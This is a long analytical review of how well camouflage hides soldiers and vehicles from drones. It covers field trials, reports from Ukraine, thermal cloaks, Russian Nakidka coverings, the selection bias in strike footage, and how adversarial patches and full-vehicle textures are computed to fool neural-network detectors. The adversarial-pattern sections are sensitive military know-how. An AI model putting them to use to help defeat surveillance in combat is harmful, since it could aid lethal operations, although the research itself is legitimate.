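Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (2025), report a pilot study from the Czech University of Defence. On a clear February day, 23 students from its Faculty of Military Leadership searched a training range with open ground and light forest. It held six targets at distances of 150 to 400 m:

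- a decoy 81 mm mortar with a plastic tube for a barrel, at 180 m
- a light command vehicle under a camouflage net at the forest edge, at 230 m
- ammunition crates and packaging
- a 120 mm mortar with a soldier kneeling beside it, at 250 m
- a 120 mm mortar in the open under grass, at 310 m
- a decoy 120 mm mortar built from logs, at 360 m.

The students did not know where the targets were. They began with the naked eye and then used six other tools in any order, for up to three minutes each. An evaluator flew the drone, a DJI Mavic 3 with a colour and a thermal camera.

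| Tool | Success rate (%) | False alarms | Misses | Targets found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | 92 | 5 | 3 | 97 |
| MOSKITO, 8× optical channel | 88 | 6 | 6 | 94 |
| Spotting scope, up to 70× | 80 | 8 | 12 | 87 |
| Binoculars, 7× | 78 | 9 | 13 | 86 |
| Aiming circle | 75 | 10 | 15 | 83 |
| Thermal scope | 70 | 12 | 18 | 80 |
| Drone | 65 | 15 | 20 | 76 |

The study reports the errors as counts, but the success rate, false alarms and misses add up to exactly 100 in every row, so they appear to be percentages of all recorded results. If so, the success rate understates the share of targets the students found, because false alarms lower it too. The last column therefore divides successes by the sum of successes and misses. The ranking stays the same, with the naked eye first and the drone last.

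That ranking is weak evidence of how drones perform in war. Observers with a clear view at a few hundred metres can rely on the naked eye, whereas a drone is most useful for looking behind cover or far beyond the front line. The order of use also complicates the comparison, because the students searched by eye first and most often used the drone last. Familiarity with the scene should have helped them with the later tools, so the lower scores for those tools suggest that inexperience, tiredness or the way the students recorded repeat sightings played a part.

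The thermal scope may have done poorly because a plastic tube, a pile of logs and a mortar that has not fired produce no heat. The scope has a 12 µm pixel pitch and a 25 mm lens, like the camera in the earlier worked example, so one pixel covers about 11 cm at 230 m, which is fine enough to show a vehicle. The study nevertheless concludes that the most effective tools were the thermal scope and the MOSKITO, a device with optical and thermal channels. The table contradicts this for the thermal scope. The MOSKITO did well, but the students identified targets through its optical channel, so its score is not evidence for combining sensors.

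The results for individual targets are harder to interpret. Using the naked eye, the students found the uncovered mortar in 100% of cases, and natural camouflage achieved nearly 90% "concealment effectiveness". If only about 10% of them found the grass-covered mortar, their average across six equally weighted targets could not exceed (5 × 100 + 10) ÷ 6 = 85%. The reported success rate is 92%, so the two figures cannot both be simple detection rates. Elsewhere the study says that natural camouflage cut detection by up to 35% with most sensors. It also credits decoys with 70% concealment, based on observers' ratings, although a decoy has to be noticed to work.

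Students with binoculars found the netted vehicle. This does not show how much the net helped, because the trial included no uncovered vehicle for comparison, and the type of camouflage, the object, the distance and the surroundings all changed together from one target to the next.

Vitoul and colleagues name a chi-square test of whether detection depended on the type of camouflage and an analysis of variance to compare the tools. They report no test values, so a reader cannot judge which differences might be due to chance. In their standard forms, both tests also assume independent observations, but every student searched the same scene repeatedly. The sample was also small. If half of all soldiers would find a certain target, the share who find it in a group of 23 could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

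The researchers acknowledge that the students' experience varied and that sparse winter vegetation made natural concealment harder. They want to repeat the trial in summer with professional soldiers and more sensors. The study gives some support to the unsurprising finding that uncovered equipment is easier to spot, but it does not settle how useful a net is against a drone.

### Camouflage seen from the air

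*Sensor Performance Modelling for Camouflage Detection in Airborne Multispectral Imagery* (Hupel, 2025), a thesis from the Bundeswehr University Munich, comes closer to a drone's view because it uses images that small drones took of camouflage materials in several bands. In one scene, two camouflaged targets are hard to see in the colour image. The thermal image shows only one of them, as a bright spot. Both appear as very dark spots in the near-infrared image, as would a net that reflects less near-infrared light than leaves do.

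A single scene cannot show how often this happens, and Hupel cautions that the data behind the thesis are limited. The experiments tested algorithms that search for unusual spectra, so they don't measure what a drone pilot would notice. The pilot of a small reconnaissance drone usually operates the sensor as well, and a six-band camera produces six image streams, more than one busy person can easily watch.

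A direct test would be to fly the same drone over the same vehicles with and without nets, at several heights and times of day, and show the footage to observers who do not know what it contains. Armies may well have done this without publishing the results. *Evaluation techniques for modern military camouflage*, a Belgian literature review, argues that drones and AI-based detection require rethinking the test methods.

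### Ukrainian guidance on nets

*How to Protect Yourself from Enemy Drones*, a Ukrainian guide for infantry, advises soldiers to check a net's pattern and texture against the surroundings, because a mismatched net will reveal their position. It recommends placing a net over equipment only if it completely hides the silhouette, with the net's outline extending beyond the vehicle and the pit it stands in. A drone's camera can view a position from the side as well as from above, so the net has to work from every direction.

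According to the guide, equipment left at a position is almost impossible to hide from drones, so vehicles should arrive only when needed, unload 300 to 1,000 m from the main position and leave quickly. One reason is that Russian analysts compare photographs taken at different times, so a net that matches the field around it perfectly may still be noticed as a new mound. After finding an object during the day, drones also return to inspect it at night, when a thermal camera may show what the net concealed in visible light.

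A net can help protect a howitzer even if a drone crew notices the net, by making the howitzer look like a pile of supplies. Drones have limited flying time, and according to the guide, the crew may move on if a position looks unimportant. A trial that only counts detections would not measure this benefit.

Winter makes camouflage harder. A Ukrainian artilleryman told UNITED24 Media's *As Ukraine Endures Extreme Cold, Soldiers Adapt Winter Camouflage* (2026) that soldiers can match the landscape when there is snow, but that without it everything looks grey and they still stand out. The trees are also bare, and snow holds tracks, which an officer described following to hidden Russian positions.

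Many of the nets in photographs from Ukraine are barriers against drones and dropped grenades rather than camouflage. According to *How to Protect Yourself from Enemy Drones*, a fishing net over a position can catch a dropped grenade, but stopping an attack drone takes metal mesh. The trade site Unmanned Airspace quotes the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, on the "now ubiquitous netting" that protects Russian vehicles and positions. Such a net may blur a vehicle's outline, but whether it survives is not evidence of how well multispectral camouflage works.

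### Thermal cloaks for soldiers

The most vivid reports of thermal camouflage failing involve people. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can't hide from Ukraine's killer night drones* describes three Russian soldiers who crossed open ground in the Donetsk region one night in late June. Their thermal blankets were colder than the summer soil and showed up as black shapes on the drone's thermal camera. When the soldiers heard the drone, they crouched and pulled the blankets tight, but the operator still saw them and dropped grenades on them.

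The same article quotes a Russian manual that tells soldiers to hang the cape in the shade for at least an hour before use, so that it reaches air temperature, and not to press it against the body, since the fabric warms at those points and shows up in a thermal image. This advice helps keep the cape from looking warm, but it would not necessarily have saved the three soldiers, because a reflective fabric at air temperature can still look cold under a clear night sky.

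Quality and training matter too. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, compares two blankets on Russian soldiers. The more expensive one roughly blended in with the night-time background, while the cheaper one showed up as a black square. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's anti-drone cloaks are useless* reports that some Russian suits sell for $47 and that soldiers often leave their heads, arms or legs uncovered. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel quoted there, says the contrast makes the cloak's wearers easier to find than they would be without it. The article adds that Ukrainian forces have reportedly used similar suits much more effectively, but it gives no detection rates for either side.

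These failures apply only partly to vehicles. A vehicle net can also leave a cold silhouette, but fit and preparation are less of a problem because the net stands clear of the vehicle on poles and usually has hours to reach air temperature. However, a soldier has no engine or exhaust, so a cloak that works well is weak evidence that a similar fabric would hide a tank.

### Multispectral coverings on vehicles

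For vehicles, the most useful assessment is in RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report on Russian tactics. It says that Russia had started to put thermal camouflage on its vehicles, which, combined with other modifications and tactics, had made tanks significantly harder to detect at stand-off ranges. The measures also made several types of anti-tank guided missile less likely to destroy a tank from beyond 1,400 m.

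It is unclear how much of this was due to the covering. Re: Russia (2023), which summarises the report, says that the Russians also modified engine compartments to reduce the heat plume from engine and exhaust, and used armoured vehicles more often at dusk and dawn. Vehicles and ground are often closer in temperature then, so even a bare tank would have been harder to see. The missile result also concerns crews who mostly aim from the ground, whereas a drone overhead has a view of the engine deck and can fly closer if the picture is unclear.

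Nakidka, a synthetic material that crews attach to a vehicle like a fitted cover, is the Russian covering that appears most often in reports. www1.ru's *T-90M "Proryv" Tanks to be Hidden from Drones Under "Nakidkas"* (2025) cites claims by Rostec, the Russian state arms company, that Nakidka reduces the probability of detection by 30% for optics and night-vision devices, and by a factor of two or three for infrared sensors.

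Such a factor means little without a distance. In the invented trial above, the probability of detection at 100 m was 80% under net B and 30% under net A, a factor of 2.7. At 50 m it was 100% under net B and 90% under net A. A drone that gets close enough will find the vehicle under either net. Rostec's claim includes no range, background or type of drone.

The radar claims are even more doubtful. Army Recognition's *How Russia Enhances Tank Camouflage with Nakidka System* repeats a claim that the material shortens radar detection range from 180 km to about 30–40 km. By the fourth-power rule, this would require removing 99.8% to 99.9% of the echo, or 26 to 31 dB. The better net in the Swedish outdoor test removed 11 to 13.5 dB. Even allowing for the rule's limits, the gap is too large to accept the claim without test data.

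Photographs confirm that Russia uses the Nakidka covering. Images from December 2024 show T-90M tanks that combine it with a radar-absorbing material called Ternovnik, according to Army Recognition's *Russia Boosts T-90M Tanks with New Camouflage to Counter Ukrainian Drone Radars*. Trench Art's *The Russians Are Making Their Tanks Disappear In The Snow* (2026) reports that a growing number of Russian tanks had Nakidka in January 2026. This suggests that the army considers it worth fitting, though commanders may also order it because little else is available. Army Recognition notes that Ukraine has captured two T-90Ms with Nakidka, but a capture does not mean that the covering failed, since a crew can lose a tank to a mine or a breakdown.

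Saab's *Camouflage for the win* says that Ukrainian forces use the company's Barracuda systems for soldiers and vehicles. It also says that thermal cameras were rare on drones at the start of the war but are now more or less standard, which makes RUSI's 2023 assessment harder to apply today. Industry sources told Asian Military Review that an undisclosed number of donated CV90 infantry fighting vehicles carry Barracuda. Neither publication gives loss rates for vehicles with and without it, and comparing them would be difficult because units may reserve covered vehicles for particular missions. The magazine also quotes a paper that found Ukrainian manoeuvre forces tended to sacrifice camouflage for coloured identification bands and to rely on speed. A bright band could undo much of a covering's concealment in visible light.

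### The selection problem in combat footage

Published drone footage shows the targets drone crews found. A vehicle that stays hidden produces no strike video, and the drone's crew may never learn that they flew over it. The footage therefore leaves out nearly all the cases where camouflage worked.

Viewers cannot judge how well cloaks work from drone videos of soldiers wearing them without knowing how many soldiers wore them. Suppose 100 soldiers with cloaks and 100 without cross the same ground, and drones find 20 of those with cloaks and 80 of those without. The cloaks have cut detection by three-quarters, but the only cloaked soldiers on video are the 20 whose cloaks failed. If the drones had found 80 of the cloaked soldiers, there would be more such videos, but each one would look much the same.

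Comparing how often cloaked and uncloaked soldiers appear on film helps only if brigades publish the same share of each kind of video. Suppose they have 20 videos of cloaked soldiers and 80 of uncloaked ones. If they publish half of the first group, because a failed cloak makes good propaganda, and an eighth of the second, the public sees ten of each and might conclude that cloaks make no difference.

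Brigades choose what to publish. Militarnyi's *Deceptive defense* reports on an assault by Russian infantry in anti-thermal ponchos, using footage from the press service of the Ukrainian brigade that defeated the assault. Euromaidan Press reports that a brigade in the Lyman area mocked the soldiers in its video for thinking their cloaks made them safe.

Accounts differ on how well a bulky white suit that Ukrainian troops nicknamed "Penguin" works. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin* says the wearer in one video was avoiding thermal drones fairly well, and concludes that even silly thermal camouflage is better than none. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian drones hit at least two soldiers in such suits, and that the bulk made their movements awkward and predictable. Both accounts could be true, and neither gives the number of wearers who got through unseen.

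Strike videos can still reveal how camouflage fails, but not how often. A black silhouette on a thermal recording is good evidence that a reflective fabric can look too cold in combat, and a viewer can often see an uncovered leg or a trail of footprints. To estimate how often vehicle camouflage fails, researchers would need to know where the vehicles were at the time, including those that the drones missed. An army could get some of this information by comparing the vehicle locations in captured records with its own earlier reconnaissance footage.

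Units can do something similar with their own equipment. *How to Protect Yourself from Enemy Drones* advises soldiers to ask friendly drone crews to photograph their positions from several angles and share the pictures. The friendly drone records the vehicle whether the net hides it well or badly, which avoids the selection problem. If the crew already knows where the vehicle is, the pictures can show the net's weak points but not how likely an observer who doesn't know the location would be to find the vehicle.

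## How adversarial patterns are computed

Nobody can tell by looking at a pattern whether it will mislead a neural network, although soldiers can judge roughly by eye whether a net matches a field. Researchers therefore search for adversarial patterns by computer, starting from random colours and improving them in thousands of small steps. Most published results come from simulation or from patterns pasted digitally into photographs, where fooling a detector is much easier than with a printed sheet on a real vehicle.

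### Improving a pattern step by step

Adhikari and colleagues computed their aircraft patches in a loop that most later studies share:

1. The program rotates and scales the current patch at random, changes its contrast and adds noise, to imitate different recording conditions.
2. It pastes a copy onto every aircraft in a batch of aerial images.
3. The detector, YOLOv2, processes the images and returns its scores.
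4. The program calculates how each colour value in the patch affects the highest score in an image, and shifts the value slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The loop then repeats with the next batch. The team went through 2,200 training images 200 times, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card. Aerial photographs have no fixed "up", so the program rotated the patches through 360 degrees, and the finished patterns consist mostly of circular shapes.

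The fourth step uses backpropagation, which normally serves to adjust a neural network's weights during training. Here the weights stay fixed and the program changes only the patch. Suppose that raising the red value of one patch element by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002. The gradient is then 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the program lowers that red value by 0.02, which should cut the score by about 0.004. Most values have a far smaller effect, but the effects add up because a patch of 256 × 256 elements with three colour values each has 196,608 values.

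The finished patch has to work on every vehicle, from every angle and in any light, which weakens it considerably. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss of effectiveness on SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They computed a separate 2 m patch for each of 24 simulated overhead images, and the model lost the vehicle in all 24. A single patch computed from 855 training images succeeded in 14 of the 24, and one limited to printable colours and coarse shapes succeeded in 10. Without the colour and shape limits, the single-image patches also removed the vehicle label from 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, compared with 6.5% for the shared patch. An image in which a small patch hides a whole vehicle may therefore show a pattern that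 works only in that image.

### What the program minimises

In its general form, the program looks for the pattern P with the lowest value of

E[S(x, t, P)] + a × N(P) + b × V(P)

S is the detector's score when the pattern, altered by a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of light, appears in image x. E is the expected value, in practice an average over many images and transformations. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, V penalises abrupt colour changes, and the weights a and b set how much each penalty counts. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, set a to 0.01 and b to 2.5 for patches against a car detector. Because the terms have different scales, the penalty with the larger weight does not necessarily matter more.

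Woo and Lee use the highest objectness score in the image for S. Objectness is YOLO's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind, and one box above the threshold is enough for a detection. If a truck has boxes scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.4, cutting the first score to 0.1 still leaves the truck detected, but the second score is then the highest, so the program lowers it next. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) multiplies objectness by the confidence for each class and lowers the highest result across all classes. A pattern that lowers only the score for "car" might leave the vehicle detected as something else.

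A pattern can have a low average detection score and still fail from some directions. If the score is 0.1 from nine directions and 0.9 from the tenth, the average is 0.18, but a drone coming from the tenth direction still finds the vehicle.

The printability penalty usually adds up, over all elements, the distance between each colour and the nearest one on a list of printable colours. Most studies use a generic list, but Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer, scanned it and found the results 46% less colourful on average than the colours they had asked for. A patch restricted to these measured colours did better than one with a generic palette against three of six segmentation models with fixed classes, and worse against two of four detectors. In the researchers' tests, neither the number of colours nor their strength explained the difference.

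The smoothness penalty, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring elements. A row with brightness values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while a row with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6. The penalty therefore favours larger blotches over speckle, and blotches survive printing and camera blur better. If the penalty's weight is too high, the panel comes out nearly plain and doesn't fool detectors.

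The evidence is mixed on whether more varied training conditions improve the patches. Woo and Lee added artificial snow, rain, fog and other changes to their training images and concluded that this did not help. Their main measure, the average cut in objectness, supports that conclusion for the roof patch, which achieved 73% when trained without weather and 54% when trained with it. But the weather-trained roof patch reduced the detector's average precision further, to 4.1% compared with 6.0%, and the weather-trained version also did better by this measure in the two other placements they tried.

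### Why altitude removes fine detail

Designers can give a pattern as many elements as they like, but a drone's camera records only what its pixels resolve. Shrestha and colleagues express the mismatch as the number of pattern elements, counted along one side, that fall within one image pixel:

ρ = R × g ÷ s

The number of patch elements across one image pixel is ρ = Rg/s, where R is the number of elements across the patch, g is the ground sample distance and s is the width of the patch. With 256 elements across 2 m, each element is 7.8 mm wide. At 5.6 cm per pixel, ρ is 256 × 0.056 ÷ 2, or about 7.2. Each pixel therefore covers about 51 elements (7.2 × 7.2) and records roughly their average colour, so a fine black-and-white chequerboard appears plain grey.

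The whole patch spans only 36 pixels in such an image. Adding elements does not change that, because the number depends only on the patch's width and the ground sample distance. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the pattern inside the loop, so that the program does not rely on detail the camera cannot record. With the camera in the first worked example, a 2 m patch would span about 42 pixels from 100 m but only four from 1,000 m, enough for a few blotches of colour. Shrinking the frame to fit the network may halve those figures.

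In one simulation, a patch was computed for 5.6 cm per pixel, the resolution of the virtual camera at an altitude of about 40 m. Its attack success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 69% from 19–30 m but only 3.6% from 50–63 m. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any altitude, so the decline was in the pattern's own effect. Each rate is based on 55 to 68 views of just three vehicle models, enough to show a steep fall but not its exact shape.

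### Patches on the roof and beside the vehicle

Adhikari and colleagues placed patches on or next to aircraft, while Woo and Lee compared a roof patch with strips laid around a car. The table gives the detectors' average precision with a random patch and with an optimised one in the same place. All patches were pasted in digitally. Without a patch, average precision was 100% for the aircraft, by construction, and 56% for the cars.

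| Placement | Random patch (%) | Optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft | 53 | 6 |
| Next to the aircraft, same size | 99 | 83 |
| On the car's roof | 20 | 6 |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 27 | 7 |
| Strips on two sides of the car | 40 | 11 |

A patch can work without touching the vehicle, because the surroundings also affect the vehicle's score. The single patch next to an aircraft had only a modest effect, but the strips on three sides of a car did almost as well as the roof patch. Their size may partly explain this, since the three strips together covered nearly twice the area of the roof patch if each measured 3.2 by 0.2 m, the printed size that Woo and Lee give. Strips on the ground also work only for a parked vehicle, and the roof patch did better when the researchers printed both kinds.

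Much of the loss came from simply covering part of the car, as with the large aircraft patch. A random patch on the car's roof reduced average precision from 56% to 20%.

A patch works best at the size it was computed for. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank their large patch to half its width and height, it reduced average precision only to 70%, while a patch computed at the smaller size reduced it to 38%. Splitting the small patch into two with about the same total area was also less effective, reducing average precision to 49%.

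### Patterns that cover the whole vehicle

A roof patch offers little protection from a drone that approaches low from the side. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the attack's success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 29% when the camera looked almost straight down and zero when it was tilted more than 60° from the vertical. Full-coverage camouflage extends the pattern over the doors, bonnet, roof and rear. Computing this pattern requires a 3D model of the vehicle and a renderer, software that calculates the image a camera would record from a given position.

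To improve the pattern, the program has to know how each element of it affects the score, and that effect passes through the image:

effect of element on score = sum over all pixels of (effect of pixel on score × effect of element on pixel)

Backpropagation through the detector gives how much the score changes with each pixel. The renderer has to provide how much each pixel changes with each element of the pattern, and a renderer that allows this to be calculated is called differentiable. If an element supplies 30% of a pixel's colour, and raising that pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.02, then raising the element by 0.1 adds about 0.006 to the score through that pixel. The most realistic renderers are generally not differentiable, and those that are simplify reflections and other effects of light to make the calculation possible.

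The first researchers to attack vehicle detectors this way had no differentiable renderer. CAMOU (2019) trained a second network to imitate the renderer and detector together, then used that network to choose a pattern. In 2020, another team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best patterns and varies them. Both methods guide the search with less information than true gradients would provide.

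From 2021, researchers turned to differentiable renderers. The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, or FCA (2022), optimised a pattern over the vehicle's whole exterior, but its simple renderer made the pattern seem more effective than it was. When Suryanto and colleagues rendered the FCA car in Unreal Engine, a video-game engine with more realistic lighting, YOLOv3's average precision rose from 52% to 92%. It was almost 100% for an unpainted car, so the pattern had lost most of its effect.

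ACTIVE (Suryanto et al., 2023) trains a neural network to reproduce Unreal Engine's realistic shading in a differentiable form. It projects a repeating pattern onto the vehicle from three directions so that one design fits different vehicle models. Average precision for detecting the patterned vehicles was 1.3% in ACTIVE's own renderer and 7.3% in Unreal Engine. This comparison favored ACTIVE because its network was trained on images from the same engine.

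In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a realistic renderer to draw the background and the unpainted parts of the car, and a differentiable renderer to draw only the pattern. They also unfold the car's surface with as little stretching as possible, so that flat printed sheets fit the curved body.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vehicle model built from photographs instead of by hand. The program represents the vehicle as a cloud of soft-edged ellipsoids, a technique known as 3D Gaussian splatting, and separates the surface's own colour from the light falling on it so that it can show the same paint under different lighting. To address the problem of averages, it keeps a difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and trains more often on the difficult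 ones. A combination that scores one point higher is used 2.7 times as often.

Each method was tested on 4,320 simulated images, covering six kinds of weather and views from ground level to directly overhead. YOLOv3's average precision was 53% for the unpainted car, 50% with FCA, 19% with ACTIVE and 2% with R-PGA. The camera was only 5 to 20 m from the car, where it records far more of a pattern than a reconnaissance drone would, so the ranking may not hold at 100 m.

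### The cost of a pattern that crews could apply

An unrestricted pattern needs a large printer and skilled installers, and it may cover the windows. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory measured how much effectiveness more practical designs lose. They attacked three detectors together (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5) in synthetic overhead images. The images imitate aerial photographs at 12.5 cm per pixel, so a car 4.5 m long spans 36 pixels.

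The table shows a cautious version of the attack success rate, which subtracts vehicles that the detector finds only after the change. The first column gives results from the renderer the team used to compute the designs, and the second gives results from Blender, a more realistic program that the team did not use in the optimisation.

| Design | Original renderer (%) | Blender (%) |
|---|---|---|
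| Unrestricted pattern | 95.8 | 70.0 |
| Blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8 | 63.8 |
| Unrestricted, but windows and similar parts left clear | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| Blocks in five background colours, windows and similar parts left clear | 12.7 | 44.6 |
| Random blocks in five background colours | 3.2 | 20.2 |
| Changed body shape, normal paint | 89.8 | 78.9 |
| Changed body shape, blocks in five background colours | 86.8 | 75.8 |

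Using coarse blocks barely reduces the pattern's effectiveness in the first renderer, which is consistent with the band-limit formula. At 12.5 cm per pixel, the camera cannot record much finer detail. Leaving the windows clear reduces effectiveness by 20 to 26 percentage points, because a car seen from above has a lot of glass.

The most practical pattern, which uses five colours taken from the background, succeeds far more often in Blender than in the renderer used to design it. This probably doesn't show that the attack is robust, because random blocks in the same colours also did much better in Blender. Two of the three detectors were already noticeably less accurate on ordinary cars there, so a smaller disturbance was enough to make them miss some cars. Part of the effect may also be ordinary camouflage rather than fooling a network, since the pattern matches the colours of the background.

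The shape-only design allowed bulges of up to 40% of the car's width, or about 70 cm on a car 1.8 m wide. Combining shape with the five-colour blocks halved that limit with little loss of success, but 36 cm bulges are still large for a vehicle that a crew has to drive. Any observer would find a car harder to detect once it no longer looks like a car, so this result is weaker evidence about neural networks than the texture results are.

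All the figures also depend on weak detectors, which were trained on synthetic images and reached an average precision of only 49% to 64% on real aerial photographs. Detectors of the same design trained on real photographs reached 80% to 96%.

### Detectors the designer cannot inspect

All these methods are white-box attacks, because they use gradients from a detector to which the designer has full access. An army will rarely have the enemy's network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes attacks that instead send images to an unknown system and observe its scores or decisions. The designer can't observe these outputs on a drone in flight, but might be able to on a captured one. Otherwise, the designer has to compute the pattern on an available network and rely on transfer to the unknown one.

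Lou and colleagues computed R-PGA on YOLOv3 and then tested it on other networks. Against four conventional detectors, average precision fell from 57–74% to 2–6%, and against a fifth, PVT, it fell from 73% to 25%. All of these networks were trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs, so they may well rely on similar features. R-PGA was much less effective against two large, broadly trained models, lowering average precision from 90% to 74% for DINO and from 94% to 67% for GLIP. A military detector trained on overhead images of tanks would differ from YOLOv3 in both training data and design, so these tests can't be used to estimate how much its precision would fall.

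Full access does not guarantee success either. Shrestha and colleagues computed their printable patch on SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet. RetinaNet lost 5.1% of the vehicles with the patch and 3.4% with an unoptimised decal of the same size. Even with the generic palette, none of the four detectors in the study lost more than 2.6 percentage points beyond the effect of the unoptimised decal. The task was harder than the one Adhikari and colleagues set, because the restrictions on colour and detail left the program only 1,386 values to adjust instead of 196,608 and the test included many oblique views, but it was also closer to what a crew could print and attach.

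DeepLabv3-R101 was the most affected segmentation model, even though the program had no access to it. It lost 77% of the vehicles with the patch and 17% with the plain decal, while SegFormer-B0 lost 13% with the patch and almost none with the decal. A network's fragility can evidently matter more than whether the designer has access to its internals.

Designers can improve a pattern's odds of success by computing it against several networks at once, which makes it less likely to rely on a quirk that only one of them has. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did this by using a weighted sum of three detectors' losses.

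### Patterns for thermal cameras

A printed colour pattern is largely invisible to a thermal camera. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) sorts earlier attacks into those that heat or cool parts of a surface, those that cover parts with insulation, and those that use materials of different emissivity. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that hot and cold elements cannot directly reproduce the detailed textures that colour patterns depend on. Heat spreads and blurs the edges of these elements, and their temperatures drift, whereas a boundary between two materials stays in place.

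In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used aluminium film with an emissivity of about 0.1 on car bodies with an emissivity of about 0.8. If both are at 313 K (40 °C) in a car park whose walls and ceiling are at 298 K, the formula given earlier yields apparent temperatures of 310 K for the paint and 300 K for the film, so the film shows up as a dark shape.

A single material offers no choice of colours, so the program optimises the outline and position of each piece. The researchers photographed a real car with a thermal camera while its engine was running, wrapped the images around a 3D model and computed five stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. Extra penalties kept the outlines smooth enough to cut. Each sticker took about 13 minutes to make and cost around $0.20.

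The researchers then tested the stickers on the model, on 1:24 scale cars heated with hot water, and on two full-size Mercedes cars. The table lists their "attack success rate" as the miss rate because they calculate it by dividing the number of cars the detector missed by the total number of cars.

| Test | Optimised stickers (%) | Random shapes (%) | No stickers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Faster R-CNN (white-box) | 96.3 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
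| Simulation, YOLOv3 (transfer) | 86.5 | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| Simulation, Cascade R-CNN (transfer) | 73.4 | 24.0 | 18.9 |
| Scale models, Faster R-CNN | 84.9 | 35.4 | 19.1 |
| Real cars, engine running, Faster R-CNN | 91.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour, Faster R-CNN | 88.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

The real-car result is strong because it rests on 3,688 images and randomly cut film had little effect on the same cars. Six other detectors missed 73% to 96% of cars, but this is limited evidence of transfer because the tests were only simulated and some of those detectors already missed many cars without the optimised stickers. With random shapes instead of optimised ones, YOLOv3 missed half the cars.

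None of these tests involved a drone. The camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 m high, and the simulation placed it no more than 8 m from the car. With the thermal camera in the earlier example, a sticker 1 m wide would appear only about seven pixels wide from 300 m.

A drone sees mainly the roof and bonnet, where the film reflects the sky. For a parked car at 298 K under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K, the formula gives an apparent temperature of 290 K for the paint and 256 K for the film, a difference of 34 degrees. Under cloud at 280 K, the difference shrinks to about 13 degrees. The program computed the outlines for a narrower range of tones, so the effect on a detector could change with the weather.

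Designers could respond by choosing from more materials. *MEC-Patch* (2026) selects from a library of about 20 metals, polymers and coatings with known emissivity and colour, and tests the result on drone images of vehicles, though it aims to mislead colour and thermal detectors together. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch whose emissivity changes electrically to suit the scene. That would address the changing sky, but changing the emissivity takes electricity, and in 2025 the US Army requested vehicle camouflage panels that need no power supply.

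## What happens when patterns are printed and seen from the air

Most of the patterns in the previous section existed only as image files. To test one outdoors, researchers have to print it, fix it to a vehicle, film the vehicle from above and run a detector on the footage. Published tests of this kind involve very few vehicles.

### An early test on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported one of the first tests of this kind in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They further trained a YOLOv3 detector on about 20,000 aerial images of cars. They then filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

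For each site, the team photographed the cars that happened to be there, used 500 to 780 of these images to compute patches, and printed the results on coated paper. The roof patch measured 1.19 × 0.84 m, the size of an A0 poster. The other design was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, on the ground around the car. The table shows the detector's average score for each car with the patch, as a percentage of its average score without one. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

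| Car and site | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, street | 25 | 26 | 34 | 43 |
| White, street | 29 | 20 | 29 | 75 |
| Grey, car park | 51 | – | – | – |
| White, car park | 75 | – | – | – |
| Blue, car park | – | 21 | – | – |

In the street, the roof patch lowered the score by 66% to 80%. In the car park, it lowered the blue car's score by 79% but the white car's by only 25%.

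The test conditions favoured the attack. The team had full access to the detector and computed each patch on pictures of the place where it would be used, taken from about the same height. An army could do that for a depot, but hardly for a vehicle that moves every day. The street footage, at 25 frames per second, also lasts only about three minutes with patches (4,699 frames) and 21 seconds without (526 frames). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the results are weak evidence of how the patches would work on other cars.

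Du and colleagues tested a random patch in simulation but did not report printing one. In the simulated car park, the random patch removed 51% of the average score. Outdoors, the optimised patch removed 49% of the grey car's score and 25% of the white car's, so any busy printed pattern might have done as well on those two cars. The evidence from the street is stronger because a random roof patch removed only 29% of the score in the simulated street.

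### Why a score ratio is not a miss rate

Du and colleagues call the measure in the table the objectness score ratio:

objectness score ratio = average score with the patch ÷ average score without it

A ratio of 0.5 means that the patch halved the detector's average score, not that the detector misses half of the cars. Suppose a detector gives two cars a score of 0.9 in every frame without patches. With patches, the first car scores 0.45 in all ten frames of a short video, while the second scores 0.9 in five frames and 0 in the other five. Both cars have a ratio of 0.5.

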